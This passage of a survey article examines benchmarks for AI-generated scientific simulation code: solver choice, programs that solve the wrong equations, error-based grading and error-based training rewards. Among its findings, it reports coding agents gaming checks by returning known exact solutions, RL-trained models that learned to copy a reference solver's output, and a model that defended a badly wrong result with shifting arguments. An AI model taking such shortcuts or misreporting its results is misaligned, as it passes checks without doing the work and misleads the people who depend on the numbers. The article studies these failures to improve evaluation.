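Gaonkar and colleagues' results table has no row for the original Llama-7B without fine-tuning because the model couldn't follow the instructions. They report that Qwen3-8B reached nearly 100% with careful prompting alone, but the table has no row for it or for GPT-4.1.

On problems this simple, models whose programs nearly always ran usually got accurate results too. Their programs ran but were inaccurate on 5 to 13 tasks in 100.

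The programs that failed on accuracy had large errors on average. Gaonkar and colleagues also give each model's mean error, counting anything above 100% as 100%. For the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, the mean over 99 programs was 4.6% and only five were inaccurate, so those five must have been off by more than 70% on average. The same calculation gives at least 60% for every other model in the table whose programs nearly always ran. An adaptive solver seldom produces errors that large on an easy equation, so many of these programs had probably set up the wrong equation or used a wrong number.

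### What the error limit misses

ODE-1000 scores don't show whether a model chose a suitable solver, although the benchmark is meant to reward that choice. All of SciPy's solvers adjust their step size, by default to keep the relative error per step to about 0.001, well below the benchmark's limit of 0.01. If a model picks the explicit solver RK45 for the cosine equation, the code takes roughly 300 small steps to reach t = 1, finishes in a fraction of a second and passes. If the coefficient were −1,000,000, it would need around 300,000 steps, but it would still pass if the grader allowed enough time.

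The benchmark would therefore also have to measure running time, on problems large enough for the waste to be noticeable. Gaonkar and colleagues compared the running times of explicit and implicit solvers in an appendix, but their scores for generated programs leave time out. For comparing explicit solvers, counting how often a program evaluates the equation would be even better, since the count doesn't depend on the computer. For implicit solvers, the grader also has to count the linear systems, because solving them is much of the work.

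The way the tasks were made also favours easy ones. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for equal numbers of stiff and non-stiff problems, and for problems on which a different solver would be unstable or very inaccurate. They checked that GPT-4.1's own solver worked, but not that the alternatives failed. The error filter kept only problems that GPT-4.1 had solved to within 1%, so it removed any hard problem that GPT-4.1 wrote but solved badly. Each remaining problem also has an exact formula for its solution, unlike most stiff equations in chemistry or biology. Gaonkar and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple equations.

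### Solver choice by newer models

In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026) scored the choice of solver separately from the answer. PETSc is a library of solvers for large scientific computations. One of their six problems is the Robertson problem, a classic stiff system of three reacting chemicals whose rate constants differ by a factor of almost a billion. The task description deliberately omits the stiffness, so the AI model has to identify it.

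The programs first had to compile, run, use memory safely and call the library properly. Those that did received separate scores for accuracy, running time and several aspects of quality, including the choice of solver. The accuracy score falls steeply as the relative error grows, to 0.37 out of 1 at an error of 0.1% and almost zero at 1%, the largest error that ODE-1000 accepts.

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each had three attempts at the Robertson problem, a stiff system of differential equations, with no chance to correct errors. Six of the nine programs passed the initial checks. Gemini's code was well structured but inaccurate because it set the solver's tolerances too loosely.

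Over all six problems, the models scored 75 to 81 out of 100 for choosing appropriate algorithms and solvers, but only 33 to 76 for correctness. These averages include only programs that passed the initial checks. The scores for appropriateness are less certain because they came from a language model, GPT-5.2. When Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same programs, the overall scores differed by only 1.1 points on average, but Zhang and colleagues had not yet compared either model's judgements with those of human PETSc experts.

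Chen and Yin (2026), in *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, gave newer models the harder task of writing a stiff solver using only Python and NumPy, without calling an existing one. The models could run their code on public cases while developing it. Chen and Yin then tested the solvers on 117 hidden models of biological systems, which often involve chemical reactions at very different speeds. To pass, a solver had to stay within a computing budget and keep its error below 0.0001 at every reported point.

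| Model | Passed | Mean time (seconds) | Passed, with added methods | Mean time, with added methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.1% | 4.7 | 90.6% | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.0% | 0.6 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 98.3% | 1.0 | 99.2% | 0.6 |

These results required far more than picking the right solver from SciPy's list. They also show why grading should include time, since GPT-5.5's solvers took over seven times as long as Claude's and passed less often.

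The columns for added methods refer to Chen and Yin's system, which diagnoses why a solver performs poorly and searches the research literature for a remedy. Simply asking a model to improve its solver was much less reliable. Across this task and two on power grids, the error fell in four comparisons and rose in five.

Chen and Yin's error limit is relative for values above 1 and absolute for values below 1, so it is strict for large quantities but can be lenient for small ones. In the Robertson problem, the concentration of one of the three chemicals never exceeds about 0.00004, so a solver could return zero for it throughout and stay within the limit.

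Choosing the settings of an existing solver remains difficult too. In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose settings for 11 physics simulators. The models chose one setting at a time, such as the time step, grid spacing or the point at which to stop iterating. A setting that is too coarse misses the required accuracy, while one that is too fine wastes computation. Cao and colleagues measured that waste by counting arithmetic operations, which makes the results comparable between computers.

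The models' first guesses met the accuracy requirement in 45% to 62% of cases, and in 34% to 50% when the requirement was strict. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, they succeeded in 66% to 81% of cases. But this trial and error used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as scanning a list of settings. Cao and colleagues suggest that models run such a scan instead of relying on their own guesses.

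Partial differential equations, which involve space as well as time, have similar limits on the time step. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* that a generated solver can run and return an array of the right shape while violating the Courant-Friedrichs-Lewy limit. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) checks running time as well as accuracy.

Even an accurate and fast answer doesn't prove that a program used a suitable solver, or any solver. The right-hand side of the cosine equation contains its solution, cos t, so a program could return that without taking a single step. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, found that about one in ten passing programs in their main experiment did something like this, returning the exact solution instead of a computed one.

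## Programs that run but solve the wrong equations

A program that returns a known solution without computing it at least gives the right answer. Other programs carry out a full calculation for a different problem from the one in the request. Take a square region one metre on each side, through which a substance spreads with a diffusivity of 0.1 m²/s. The concentration stays at zero along the left edge, 1 mole per square metre enters through the right edge every second, and nothing crosses the top or bottom. The region starts empty, and a program must simulate the first two seconds. Nothing varies from top to bottom, so the equation is

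∂c/∂t = D ∂²c/∂x², with D = 0.1

where c is the concentration and x the distance from the left edge. The table shows the exact concentrations after two seconds, in moles per cubic metre, for this problem and for three others that each differ from it by one change. The last column gives the relative L2 error over the three points.

| Problem solved | Left edge | Middle | Right edge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
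| As requested | 0 | 1.51 | 5.04 | none |
| D = 1 instead of 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 79% |
| No ∂c/∂t term | 0 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 115% |
| Left edge sealed | 0.61 | 1.58 | 5.05 | 12% |

All four answers are smooth curves that rise from left to right, and none of them looks wrong. A test that checked only the right edge, with a tolerance of 1%, would pass the version with the sealed left edge.

A solver counts as converged when its answer nearly satisfies the equations in the program. All four versions can converge, because the residual measures only how well the answer satisfies those equations, whether or not they match the request. A finer grid doesn't help either, since it only brings each answer closer to the exact solution of the program's equation. This is a failure of verification rather than validation, because the program doesn't solve the equation stated in the request.

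### How often generated simulations do this

The diffusion problem comes from MooseBench, which Song, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (first posted in May 2026, revised that December). MOOSE is an open-source platform for simulations that combine several kinds of physics, such as heat, flow and deformation. Its users write an input file that lists the terms of the equations, the materials and the boundary conditions. MooseBench has 220 requests, nearly half about heat conduction, written as an engineer would phrase them and without MOOSE commands. Each request comes with an expert's input file as a reference.

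Song and colleagues had three models write one file per request. They later tested newer models in a second setup, in which the model wrote a specification of the problem before writing the file. The table shows how many files ran and how the problem in each file compared with the expert's. "Undecided" means the comparison found no definite violation but left some items open.

| Model | Ran, out of 220 | All checks satisfied | Undecided | Wrong problem |
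|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-5.4, with specification | 132 | 39 | 18 | 75 (57%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, with specification | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, with specification | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

The criterion for "ran" is generous, because a file could meet it by starting to solve before its first error. But even among the first three models' files that ran to completion, 39% to 56% solved the wrong problem. The most common faults in these models' 180 faulty files were wrong coefficients (104 files) and wrong boundary conditions (83 files).

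Writing a specification first made little difference to GPT-5.4. The two newest models in the table are at opposite extremes, so the results don't show a simple trend with model age. The scores probably understate what current models can do, because each model had a single attempt and the GPT models ran without reasoning. Reasoning greatly improved a small Qwen3 model's choices on the equations that only looked stiff.

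To find out how often a wrong term leaves the answer almost unchanged, Song and colleagues solved the first three models' files for 98 of the requests and measured the relative L2 error against the reference solution. Of the 294 files, 120 finished and gave results that could be compared. The error exceeded 1% in 56 of the 63 files with a definite violation, but in only 6 of the 48 that satisfied every check. The median error was 193% for the files with a violation and 0.004% for those that satisfied every check. An answer of zero everywhere would have an error of 100%.

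One of the faulty files with an accurate answer had replaced the equation for a stretched bar with an equivalent diffusion equation, but the comparison didn't detect the equivalence. Two files with the right equations were still off by about 100%. They had to resolve a chemical layer about 0.3 mm thick, but their grids and the reference grids were several times too coarse.

A completed run is a poor guide to correctness on other platforms as well. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI agents on 126 fluid-flow tasks for the simulator OpenFOAM, using the same language model in each. Foam-Agent completed 75 tasks, but only 5 of its results met all the numerical and physical criteria. ChatCFD completed only 44, but 21 of its results met the criteria, so ranking the two by completed runs would favor the agent with fewer acceptable results. The paper's own agent completed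 123 tasks, with 52 acceptable results. On the paper's harder set of 100 tasks, it completed 72, with 6 acceptable results.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, found a similar gap in 30 simulations of wind around buildings. A basic agent earned full marks for its files and records on 28, but earned marks for its numbers on only 6. Neither OpenFOAM study separates wrong equations from other faults, such as coarse grids or missing output, so their figures don't measure the same thing as MooseBench's.

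### Reading the equation from the input file

Without running the simulations, Song and colleagues found the MooseBench input files that set up the wrong problem. A MOOSE input file represents each term of an equation as a separate object called a kernel. A file for the diffusion problem has one kernel for ∂c/∂t, another for the diffusion term, and an object for each boundary condition.

Their verifier uses a table to find the mathematical term each kernel stands for. It then finds the term's coefficient, which may be in another part of the file under the name of a material property. After collecting all the terms, boundary conditions and starting values, it compares each with its counterpart in the expert's file. Numbers must agree to one part in a million. For the second version of the diffusion problem above, it would report a coefficient of 1 where the expert's file has 0.1. If the file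 contains an object that isn't in the table, the verifier marks the affected items as undecided.

Song and colleagues tested the verifier by automatically altering the experts' files. They made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable or splitting one diffusion term into two whose coefficients add up to the original, and the verifier accepted all of them. A simpler object-by-object comparison of the files would have rejected 742. They also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286, left 9 undecided and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18.

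Rerunning some of the altered files in MOOSE confirmed most of this. All 77 rewrites left the solution unchanged, and 75 of the 80 comparable harmful changes altered it. However, all the harmful changes in this audit were of kinds the verifier was built to detect, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of fault.

The verifier doesn't check the grid, the coordinate system or whether the solver converged, and it works on only one platform. Its table covers all but 4 of the 766 terms in MooseBench's references, but files outside the benchmark may use many other kernels. Song and colleagues expect the method to carry over to languages such as FEniCS and FreeFEM, where equations are also written term by term. OpenFOAM doesn't expose its equations this way. The comparison is also literal, so it flags correct files that use different units or mirrored geometry.

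An error in the expert's file would count against a correct program. While revising the benchmark, Song and colleagues found 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign in 34 of the 220 reference files, and corrected the signs before computing the results above. MOOSE treats a positive coefficient in a reaction term as consumption, which is easy to get backwards.

### Repairs are only as good as the specification

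Outside a benchmark there is no expert's file to compare with, so the obvious substitute is the specification that the model extracts from the request. Song and colleagues tested whether models could repair their files using the verifier's report on how each file differed from that specification. For comparison, they asked the same models to check the files against the specification themselves. Each model had one chance to repair each file. The scores are the percentage of checks against the expert's file that a file passes, with more serious checks counting for more.

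| Model | Before repair | Self-check, own specification | Report, own specification | Self-check, expert's | Report, expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.1 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 84.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.0 | 62.5 | 60.7 | 75.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.9 | 76.3 | 71.5 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 91.1 |

When it used the model's own specification, the report made the files worse for three of these four models. For example, if a model writes the correct diffusivity of 0.1 in the file but misreads it as 1 in the specification, the report lists the 0.1 as a violation, and the model changes it to 1. Of the 35 drops in GPT-5.4 mini's scores, 28 followed this pattern. The self-check never caused this kind of drop for that model and caused it only twice for GPT-5.4.

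More of GPT-5.4's files ran after repair with the report (143) than after repair with the self-check (138), even though the files repaired with the report were less faithful to the request. Checking only whether the files ran would not have revealed this problem.

With the expert's specification, all four models did better with the report than with the self-check. For the three models that had done worse with the report, Song and colleagues also corrected the models' own specifications in three steps, and the report's advantage grew at each step. Comparing a file with a specification is therefore largely solved for this part of MOOSE, but getting the specification right is harder.

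A study of a single, much more complicated model supports the same conclusion. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed guide to simulating an electrode that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, including every equation, parameter and numerical method. Researchers working with Claude Opus 5 used the finished guide to build three versions that matched the commercial program COMSOL to within 0.7% of the peak current. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 built six more versions with no human help, and these gave virtually the same results.

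Castro and colleagues then planted one error in each of four copies of an earlier guide and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8. The model found a reversed sign and a wrong unit by itself, and a missing term in a conservation law after a hint. It never found the fourth error, a missing correction for how slowly substances diffuse through a porous material. The resulting simulation converged at every stage and conserved charge to about two parts in a hundred billion. It also matched the laboratory measurements, because fitting the simulation to them had pushed another parameter 41% below its value in the other builds. Detection depended mostly on whether the guide contradicted itself, and Castro and colleagues had omitted this correction throughout.

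### Wrong results with good explanations

Asking the model whether a suspicious result is right can make matters worse. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience of MOOSE or fluid mechanics used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, later replaced by GPT-5.5, to simulate a reactor. Methane flows through the reactor's hot tube and deposits carbon on copper foil as graphene, a layer one atom thick. The study covers one researcher, one reactor and 71 prompts, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

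Chiang and He call a simulation that converges to a plausible but wrong result a "false summit". One arose because both models left the gas's density, ρ, out of the term for methane carried by the flow. They used ∇·(uY) instead of ∇·(ρuY), where u is the gas's velocity, Y is methane's share of its mass, and ∇· gives the net outflow from a small region.

Suppose methane's share of the gas, Y, is the same everywhere and nothing reacts. In steady flow, as much gas mass leaves each region as enters it, so ∇·(ρu) = 0. The correct term, Y∇·(ρu), is therefore also zero, and Y stays uniform. The wrong term is Y∇·u. As the gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 kelvins, its density falls to about a quarter, so it speeds up and ∇·u reaches about 100 per second. The wrong term therefore removes methane even though nothing reacts. The resulting dip in methane lay over the copper foil, where the real reaction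 would also produce one.

In another case, the simulated graphene covered 98.5% of the foil within half a second, about 200 times too fast, although the solver had converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was nearly perfect. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude justified it using the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the flow supplies material. Prompted twice more, Claude gave a more detailed version of the argument, then a different argument for the same conclusion. The actual cause was an inverted formula for the gas density, one of several faults the researcher found by checking the equations by hand.

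A wrong number can also persist because no one checks it. GPT set the gas's speed at the inlet to 14.6 m/s, and the mistake survived 13 prompts because the check at that stage covered only the shape of the flow. A hand calculation would have revealed it. At the inlet's temperature of 300 kelvins and the reactor's low pressure, about 1,750 cubic centimetres of gas enter every second through a tube with a cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres, which gives a speed of 3.45 m/s.

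Chiang and He recommend similarly simple checks for the false summits. With the reactions switched off, methane's share should differ by no more than 0.01% between inlet and outlet, even if the model offers an explanation for a larger gap. The time to cover the foil should be roughly the number of carbon sites divided by the rate of deposition. Chiang and He also gave the models four instructions taken from the literature, including the correct methane term. These cut the number of prompts needed for the final stage from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude, but the 200-fold error occurred in a run that included these instructions.

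### Silent errors in simulations of atoms

In simulations of individual atoms, a wrong setting can also corrupt the physics even when every equation is right. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort mistakes by their consequences and illustrate this with the time step. Suppose a user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Using 1 femtosecond instead is a benign error that only makes the run slower. Using 10 is a loud error that crashes the run. Using 3 is a silent error, because the simulation finishes and returns plausible data with the wrong thermodynamics.

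Park and colleagues offer this as an example and did not measure it, but a study of water found the same kind of effect. Asthagiri, Pinheiro dos Santos and Beck (2025), in *Equipartition and the temperature of maximum density of TIP4/2005 water*, simulated 32,768 water molecules with steps of different lengths. With steps of 0.25 or 0.5 femtoseconds, the simulated water was densest at 4 °C, as real water is, but this temperature fell to 0 °C with steps of 2 femtoseconds and −4 °C with steps of 4. The longer steps are too long to capture the rapid rocking of the molecules, so energy no longer spreads evenly among their motions. Even the 2-femtosecond step in Park and colleagues' example would be too long for finding the temperature of greatest density, so a program could follow its instructions exactly and still get that temperature wrong.

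The silent errors that Park and colleagues measured came from options in LAMMPS, a widely used simulator. In one task, an agent had to record how far lithium ions move through a battery liquid. It was supposed to correct for the drift of the whole liquid, but in 99 of 100 scripts it chose an option that subtracts the lithium ions' own average drift. All the scripts were valid LAMMPS code. When a stronger model marked the relevant passages in the LAMMPS manual for the agent, 66% of the scripts passed.

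A system of several agents that checked one another's work ran the whole calculation 30 times. Four runs ended in silent errors and none in loud ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same tools and instructions made silent errors in 12 of 30 runs and a loud error in one. Almost all of the single agent's serious failures would therefore have reached the user as ordinary results.

In *MDGYM*, Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems by comparing the agents' results with reference values. They gave 200 simulations of materials and molecules to combinations of three agent programs and four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. The best combination solved 69% of the easy problems and 30% each of the medium and hard ones. Weaker models often failed early because of syntax errors, while stronger ones completed more simulations but got physically wrong results.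 Unclear instructions probably do not explain the failures, because five students who work on such simulations repeated 50 of the problems from the same descriptions, and all 95 quantities they calculated agreed with the reference values.

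## Grading by error against a reference solution

MDGYM could grade a simulation without reading its code because it had reference values to compare the results with. The same approach works for a whole field of numbers, such as the temperature throughout a metal plate. The grader gives the model an equation, lets it use any method, and measures the error in its answer against an exact or nearly exact solution. Any mistake that significantly affects the answer increases this error, whether it is a wrong coefficient, an unstable solver or a careless subtraction. But the grader needs a trustworthy reference solution, and someone still has to decide how large an error to accept.

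### One problem from start to finish

*PDEAgent-Bench*, which appeared in May 2026, has 645 problems of this kind, on subjects such as heat, waves, fluid flow and the deformation of solids. In one of them, a current carries a substance diagonally across a square while the substance also diffuses:

−0.05 (∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) + 2 ∂u/∂x + 2 ∂u/∂y = f

Here u is the concentration relative to a background level, and f is a known source. The benchmark uses the solution u = sin(2πx) sin(2πy), with f computed from it, so the exact value of u is known at every point.

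The model receives the equation, the region, the boundary values, f, and a grid of 100 × 100 points at which its program must report u. It doesn't receive the reference solution or the pass marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program that divided the square into a 64 × 64 mesh, solved the equation on that mesh, and evaluated the solution at the 10,000 required points.

Grading has three stages, and a program that fails one goes no further. It must run and return finite numbers in the right format, its relative L2 error must be small enough, and it must finish in time. The limits come from a baseline, a well-configured solver that the makers ran on the same problem:

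largest error allowed = the larger of 10 × baseline error and 0.000001

longest time allowed = 3 × baseline time

The factor of 10 allows a somewhat coarser mesh or simpler method than the baseline's. The baseline's error on this problem was 0.0000902, so the limit was 0.000902. Gemini's program failed because its error was 0.000992, about 10% over the limit.

Gemini's program had used only 2 of the 31 seconds allowed. With methods like this one, the error usually falls at least as fast as the square of the mesh spacing, so a 68 × 68 mesh would probably have met the error limit. But the benchmark's error limit is secret, so Gemini had no way to tell that its mesh was slightly too coarse. An engineer who asks for a calculation can normally say how accurate it has to be.

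The table shows this program and three others by Gemini.

| Problem | Error | Error allowed | Seconds | Seconds allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves in a disc | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 | 21.1 | pass |
| Substance in a current | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 | 31.2 | too inaccurate |
| Deformed quarter disc | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 | 4.8 | too slow |
| Waves in a square with a hole | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 | 28.1 | too inaccurate |

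The program for the quarter disc was more than three times as accurate as the baseline and failed only because it took too long. The program for the square with a hole was off by about one part in 770,000, which is accurate enough for almost any engineering purpose. It failed because the baseline was so accurate on that problem that the allowed error was the minimum, 0.000001.

### Pass rates and kinds of failure

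Each model wrote one program per problem and library and couldn't run it before it was graded. DOLFINx, the main library, covers all 645 problems. Firedrake and deal.II cover fewer, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. DOLFINx and Firedrake use Python, and deal.II uses C++.

| Model | DOLFINx (645 problems) | Firedrake (510) | deal.II (313) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
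| Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Three agent systems built on GPT-5.4 did no better with DOLFINx than GPT-5.4 alone. These models all predate the GPT-6 series, so current pass rates are probably higher.

For most systems, the most common failure was still that the program didn't run or returned output in the wrong format. DeepSeek V3.2 failed almost entirely at this stage. The stronger models also failed many problems at the later checks. With Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini's programs ran but were too inaccurate. With deal.II, 32.3% passed and another 35.1% were accurate but too slow, so Gemini's score would have more than doubled without the time limit.

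The exact limits matter less for the ranking. On DOLFINx, the top three models stayed in the same order for error limits from 2 to 100 times the baseline's error, although all the pass rates rose with the limit. Changing the time limit from one to five times the baseline's time moved each model's pass rate by at most four percentage points.

A second test gave GPT-5.4 up to three attempts per problem. After a failure, it received the error message, its program's measured error or its running time, but never the reference solution or the limits. Its pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% with DOLFINx, from 38.0% to 43.7% with Firedrake, and from 19.2% to 26.8% with deal.II. The feedback helped mainly with programming mistakes, such as incorrect library calls, and less with unsuitable methods.

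In another experiment, Gemini received a program with the routine parts already written and had to supply only the mathematics, the mesh and the solver settings. This raised its pass rate by two to four points per library. Routine code therefore accounts for few of its failures, even though getting a program to run was the main obstacle for most systems.

### Reporting the error itself

A pass mark does not show how accurate a program is. Among the DOLFINx programs that passed, GPT-5.4's had an average error about ten times as large as Opus 4.7's. Part of that gap may arise because the two models passed different sets of problems.

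In *CodePDE*, Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025) reported the numerical error of generated programs and compared it with that of programs written by experts. They asked 16 models for programs to solve five kinds of equation, ran each program on 100 cases from published datasets, and scored it by its average relative L2 error. They also recorded running times and checked whether the answers converged as the grid became finer. Of the first drafts, 41% ran without errors, and this rose to 84% after the models saw the error messages and made up to four more attempts.

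The next table gives the lowest errors among the 12 models in the main results. The middle column uses the most accurate of the 32 programs that each model wrote for each equation. For the last column, the models received the most accurate programs so far, along with their errors, and tried to improve on those programs.

| Equation | Expert's program | Best generated program | Best after refinement |
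|---|---|---|---|
| Advection (a shape carried along by a flow) | 0.103% | 0.097% | 0.082% |
| Burgers (steepening waves) | 0.036% | 0.012% | 0.011% |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.229% | 1.99% | 1.74% |
| Compressible flow | 1.89% | 2.41% | 1.31% |
| Darcy (flow through porous rock) | 0.480% | 0.480% | 0.478% |

The generated programs beat the experts' on four of the five equations, though only barely on Darcy flow. The exception was reaction–diffusion, where the expert used an exact formula for the reaction and the models usually approximated it step by step.

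The models had a lot of help in reaching these figures, since choosing the best of 32 programs by error requires the reference solution. With a single attempt and no debugging, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error across the five equations was 14.9%, compared with 0.44% for the full procedure.

The size of an error can also hint at its cause. On Darcy flow, the best unrefined programs from DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku were off by 100%, the same error as a program that returns zero everywhere. Their problem is clearly different from that of a reaction–diffusion program that is off by 2%, but a test with a 1% limit would record both only as failures.

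### Using the error as feedback

*PDE-SHARP* (Fazliani and Udell, 2025) uses three language models as judges, which are given the size of each candidate program's error and propose changes. In one reaction–diffusion problem, the starting program had an error of 0.166. The judges tried a more elaborate way of alternating between reaction and diffusion, and the error rose to 0.185. They then tried an implicit method, but it handled the boundaries wrongly and the error rose to 0.301. They went back to the earlier version and looked for a smaller fault.

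They traced the error to the exact formula for the reaction, which lost digits to cancellation when u was close to 0 or 1. Rewriting that line cut the error to 0.002. Under a 1% limit, the first three versions would all have received the same mark, and the judges would have had no sign that they were making the program worse.

For advection, the same feedback led Fazliani and Udell's judges to abandon the exact solution, which is easy to write down because the starting shape just moves along unchanged. The expert's program used the exact solution, yet its error in Li and colleagues' table was 0.103%. Fazliani and Udell point out that the reference data came from a numerical method, so the exact solution doesn't quite match them. When an error of about 0.1% wouldn't go away, the judges switched to a numerical method similar to the one behind the reference, and the measured error fell to as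 little as 0.052%.

Fazliani and Udell present this as successful adaptation to the data, but the program got worse at solving the advection equation as its score improved. So although the generated programs scored slightly better than the expert on advection, that doesn't show that they solved the equation better.

### From broken code to wrong numbers

If better models make fewer programming mistakes, a larger share of their remaining failures should be programs that run and return a wrong number. Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, tested this on programs for quantum computers. They chose five kinds of problem, at sizes small enough for a conventional program to compute the right answer. Each of five models had up to ten turns per run, with feedback after every failure. The run ended when the generated program's answer was within a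 tolerance of the conventional program's.

The success rates in the table are averages over all five models. The last two columns are for GPT-5.2, the best of them, which had up to 800 attempts at each kind of problem.

| Problem | Solved within 1, 5 and 10 turns | GPT-5.2's failed attempts | Share that ran but gave a wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a simple magnet | 29.5%, 78.5%, 88.0% | 45 | 37.8% |
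| Best way to divide a network | 25.3%, 80.3%, 90.5% | 42 | 52.4% |
| Energy of a hydrogen molecule | 12.8%, 26.3%, 29.0% | 43 | 90.7% |
| Particles and fields in one dimension | 0.5%, 5.5%, 9.0% | 670 | 71.3% |
| Electrons hopping through a crystal | 0%, 0.5%, 2.8% | 762 | 0.1% |

Wrong numbers were GPT-5.2's most common failure on every problem except the hopping electrons, where most programs ran out of time. DeepSeek V3.2's most common failure on all five problems was invalid code, mostly because it mixed explanations in ordinary language into the program. The other three models fell between these two. Baresi and colleagues conclude that errors shift from broken code to wrong numbers as models become larger and more capable.

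The pattern is plausible, but it is based on only five models, and DeepSeek's formatting habit has little to do with scientific ability. A model with a larger share of wrong numbers among its failures also doesn't necessarily produce more of them. On the hydrogen molecule, wrong numbers made up about 90% of failures for both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, but GPT-5.2 produced 39 and Qwen about 620. On the particles and fields, GPT-5.2 did produce more wrong numbers than Qwen, about 480 against 240, because more of its programs returned a number.

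The shift isn't complete in other fields either, since most systems in *PDEAgent-Bench* still failed mainly because their programs didn't run. Finite element libraries are large and change often, which probably keeps programming mistakes common there.

Including the correct answer in the feedback, as was done in half of the runs, made no significant difference. Baresi and colleagues infer that developers without a reference may still get correct programs after a few turns. This overlooks that the other half of the runs still used the reference to decide when to stop. Without it, a developer might have five programs with five different answers and no way to tell which, if any, is right.

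### Error as a training reward

Developers can also use the error to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For code, the reward is often 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. In July 2026, Cai and colleagues replaced this with a reward that depends on the error. A program that crashes, or returns output of the wrong shape or values that aren't finite, gets 0. Any other program gets

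reward = e^(−error / 0.05) × residual factor

The error is again the relative L2 error. Without the residual factor, an error of 0.1% gives a reward of 0.98, 1% gives 0.82, 5% gives 0.37, and 50% gives almost nothing. The residual factor lowers the reward if the answer satisfies the equation noticeably better or worse than the reference solution does. It compares the answer's residual with the reference's rather than with zero because a numerical reference has a small residual of its own.

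An experiment on whether grading the error helps compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained only to write programs that ran, and the other was also rewarded for accuracy. A test case counted as solved if the error was at most 1%. On the eight kinds of equation used in training, single attempts solved 58% of cases without the accuracy reward and 71% with it. On ten other equations, the figures were 3% and 10%.

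The residual factor's contribution is less clear. On the training equations, the model with the full reward solved 68% of cases, slightly fewer than the version without the factor. On the new equations, it solved 57% within eight attempts, compared with 33% without the factor, but the runs may have differed in other ways.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the full reward solved 89% of cases on the training equations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 24%. The smaller model had an advantage because it had first been trained on example programs for the same eight kinds of equation.

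The results on Darcy flow suggest that the reward measured agreement with the reference solver more than accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model's best programs typically had an error of exactly zero, and the smaller models' had errors of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. No ordinary solver could come that close to the true solution on a grid with only 32 or 48 points per side, in rock whose properties varied from place to place. The models had presumably learned to write programs that repeat the reference solver's calculation, including its discretization error.

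### What a single error figure can hide

A loose error limit can make a pass nearly meaningless. *PDEAgent-Bench* uses a much finer numerical solution as the reference for 109 problems that had no exact solution available. It kept a problem if the baseline was within 5% of that reference. The limit is ten times the baseline's error, so it can be close to 50%, and the loosest is 0.49. A program could pass that problem by returning just over half the reference value at every point. Half of the limits are below about 0.0023 and 95% are below 0.0048, so such loose limits are rare. A cap is being considered for future versions.

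Even with a strict limit, the measured error depends on how the grader combines the errors at each point. Suppose dye fills the left half of a channel one metre long, ending in a sharp front, and a program puts the front one centimetre too far to the right. The total absolute error is 2% of the total amount of dye. The relative L2 error is 14%, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The largest error at any point is 100%. All three figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the user needs the amount of dye, the general shape of the field, or the exact moment when the dye reaches an intake pipe.

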